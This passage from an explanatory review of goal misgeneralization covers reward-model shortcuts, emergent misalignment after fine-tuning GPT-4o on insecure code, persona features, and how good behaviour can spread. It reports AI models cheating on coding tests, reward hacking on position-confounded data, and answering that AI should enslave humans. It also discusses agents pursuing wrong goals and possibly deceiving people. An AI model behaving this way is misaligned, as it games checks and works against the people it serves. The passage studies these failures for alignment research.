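Reward models are better evidence. A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train the language model or to choose among its answers. It learns from pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the predicted probability that A is better is

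P(A is better) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ turns a number into a probability, as in last-layer retraining. Anything that tends to distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones can raise the score, even if it has nothing to do with quality.

In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model for questions about images on each of three existing datasets, starting from a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters. They then tested each reward model on all three datasets. Average accuracy was 91.4 percent on the dataset used for training but 68.1 percent on the other two, where guessing would score 50.

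The models had learned to judge answers largely without the image. Removing the images from both training and testing lowered accuracy on the familiar datasets by only 1.2 points on average. In one dataset, the creators had made bad answers by adding false details to good ones, so irrelevant description became a sign of a bad answer.

Length is a simpler shortcut. The preferred answer was the longer one in 67.8 percent of pairs in one dataset but only 31.5 percent in another, where, ignoring ties, the shorter answer was usually preferred. A reward model that learned to rely on length from either dataset would tend to favour the wrong answer in the other. Length did not explain everything, however, because a reward model trained without images remained highly accurate on test sets in which preferred and rejected answers were equally long.

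Li and colleagues' correction works as follows:

1. Train two copies of the reward model together, one with images and one without.
2. For each pair of answers, calculate both models' losses, L with the image and L_text without it.
3. Multiply the loss of the model with images by L_text / (L + L_text).
4. Discard the text-only model after training.

If L is 0.3 and L_text is 0.9, the pair gets a weight of 0.75. If the text-only model does well on the pair and L_text is only 0.1, the weight is 0.25. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that can't be settled from the text alone.

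This raised average accuracy on the six shifted tests from 68.1 to 78.5 percent and lowered it on the familiar datasets from 91.4 to 90.2 percent, leaving about half of the gap between them. The remedy also requires knowing that the shortcut is in the text, but not which words or patterns make it up.

The shortcuts affected which answers the reward models selected. Li and colleagues generated 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Without this selection, the result on a test of visual questions was 43.4. Selecting with a standard reward model trained on one of the datasets lowered it to 39.9, while the corrected version raised it to 44.5. The other standard reward models also gave better results than no selection, so a reward model with shortcuts can still be useful.

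These experiments support the claim that pretraining does not reliably remove a bias that training rewards, but the large differences it made on Waterbirds are evidence against the claim that it never does.

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a similar result in language models trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. As in CoinRun, every training label was correct, but the models learned to favour the position, and the change carried over to data they had not trained on.

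### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can also change behaviour far outside its subject. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. According to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a Nature Asia press release about the published study, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 20 percent of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave no misaligned answers.

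Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. The rate depends heavily on the questions asked. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the 20 percent figure comes from eight selected questions, and that the rate was 6 percent on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance.

*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups emergent misalignment with goal misgeneralization as forms of unintended generalization. But Betley and colleagues trained the model on bad behaviour, whereas CoinRun rewarded only the intended outcome. Emergent misalignment is therefore more useful as evidence about what determines a model's behaviour in situations its fine-tuning data don't cover.

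One explanation is that the model learned many kinds of character in pretraining, and fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the unpleasant ones. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect after fine-tuning on bad advice in areas such as health, law and car maintenance. They broke GPT-4o's internal activations into features and looked for those that fine-tuning had strengthened. The most influential feature was usually active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

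*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) traced similar features in four open models to web text. The closest matches among a million documents from a pretraining collection included recurring stories about villains and domination.

Nadaf tested the explanation by blocking a small set of internal directions that distinguish reckless speakers from careful ones. Blocking them throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect. But blocking the selected directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the result does not isolate what makes that behaviour spread. Nadaf found the directions in a model that had already learned to follow instructions, so it is unclear whether they came from pretraining.

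*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a rival explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. This cannot fully explain the misalignment, because Wang and colleagues found similar levels of it after fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could predict how well aligned a model's answers to particular questions would be after narrow fine-tuning, using only its activations on those questions before fine-tuning. Even the pretrained model's activations worked. Together with the controlled experiment on artificial tasks described earlier, these results are good evidence that pretraining influences behaviour in situations that fine-tuning doesn't cover.

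### Good behaviour can spread too

If narrow training can make a model broadly worse, it might also make one broadly better. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then trained it on 120 examples of secure code, which reduced misaligned answers to 0.1 percent. Similarly brief training on correct health advice, a different subject, reduced them to 0.5 percent.

The strongest evidence comes from an OpenAI study by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They replaced 5 percent of a model's ordinary reinforcement-learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and caution. They then compared this model with one given the same amount of training on ordinary data alone, using tests built independently of the new conversations.

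| Subjects of the new conversations | Tests | Improved | Average change (points) | Significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve areas, including health and law | 53 | 44 | +9.1 | 3 |
| Health only | 19, none on health | 17 | +11.3 | 1 |

(The two averages cover different tests, so they do not show that health conversations work better than a mixture.)

The health-only result is more surprising because the model cheated much less on coding tasks, which are unrelated to health. On a test of impossible tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, the score rose from 0.136 to 0.400, where higher scores mean less cheating. That still leaves plenty of room for improvement. A smaller gain on a general test of misalignment could have been due to chance.

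Some of the improvement may come from preferences shared by the automated graders used in training and testing. This is unlikely to explain all of it, because the tests varied widely in format and grading. Scores on different alignment tests were only weakly correlated across OpenAI's models (0.107 on average), so a good score on one test is weak evidence of a good score on another.

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, found a similar effect in a model with 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 safe answers to one kind of harmful request, such as asking for help with harassment. The model also became safer on other kinds of harmful request, including some filtered out of the training data. They repeated this with safe answers based on four ethical outlooks. The outlooks that worked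 best with varied safety training were not always the best with narrow training, so results on familiar requests did not reliably predict how far good behaviour would spread.

These studies are good evidence against the view that training usually teaches only narrow habits. They do not contradict the argument about scale, because the researchers in each study chose examples that rewarded the behaviour they wanted.

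### Telling a model what people want

The CoinRun agents learned from scratch and had no language, so nobody could tell them to get the coin. A pretrained language model already represents a lot about what people want, and a user can give it a goal in words.

Words can change what a model learns as well as what it does. When Betley and colleagues presented the insecure code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The code was nearly the same, so the stated purpose must have made the difference. (Nadaf did not find this difference in the answers of a smaller model, where few answers were misaligned with either version.)

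But a model can represent the right goal without acting on it, just as networks trained on Waterbirds could recognise the birds and still rely on the background. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of arithmetic problems with two unknown values. In each, the model asked for the values and then answered. The prompt also told it to give the answer once it knew all the values. When a new problem was 6 + 2, which had no unknown values, Gopher still asked "What's 6?" Gopher dates from 2021, and newer models follow instructions much better, so this result shows only that a model can follow a pattern in its examples instead of a clear instruction.

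Developers can also train on more varied situations. Fine-tuning on varied shortcuts in SpuriVerse improved accuracy on shortcuts absent from the fine-tuning data, which suggests that developers need not anticipate every proxy. But they still need to include situations where following a proxy is the wrong choice. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to book restaurants for a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. It might keep booking them during the pandemic, even if it knew that the user preferred video calls, because meeting in restaurants had always been the right choice in training.

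One way to find useful variety is to train on the situations where an agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports promising results with this approach, but current versions do not prevent goal misgeneralization in every case.

### Classification errors and goals

Most of the gaps in earlier sections are classification errors, and it is debatable whether they have anything to do with goals. Shah and colleagues do treat image shortcuts as goal misgeneralization. They describe a classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background as having the goal of detecting snow. This is reasonable under their definition, in which a "goal" is only a task that the behaviour fits.

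The classifier has no such goal in the ordinary sense of the word. It labels one photograph at a time and does nothing to bring about snow. An agent can take many steps towards an outcome and work around obstacles, which is why Langosco and colleagues consider a wrong goal potentially more dangerous than a lost capability.

The analogy between image classifiers and agents is strongest for causes and remedies. In both Waterbirds and CoinRun, the training data barely distinguish two rules or do not distinguish them at all, and training on examples that separate the rules helps. The analogy is much weaker for consequences. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if an agent plans with a wrong goal, understanding its environment better can make it more effective at pursuing that goal. Better bird recognition does not make a Waterbirds model more effective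 at pursuing backgrounds. Evidence about image classifiers therefore cannot show that an AI system would make long-term plans or deceive people.

Even for CoinRun, the main evidence that the agent has a goal is that its behaviour looks directed. Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test that compares how probable an agent's path is if it is pursuing some goal with how probable it is if the agent is following a fixed rule that links its observations to its actions. The test correctly identified goal misgeneralization in a small grid world, but the researchers had constructed the paths themselves. They did not apply the test to the trained CoinRun agents, for which the calculation would have been much harder.
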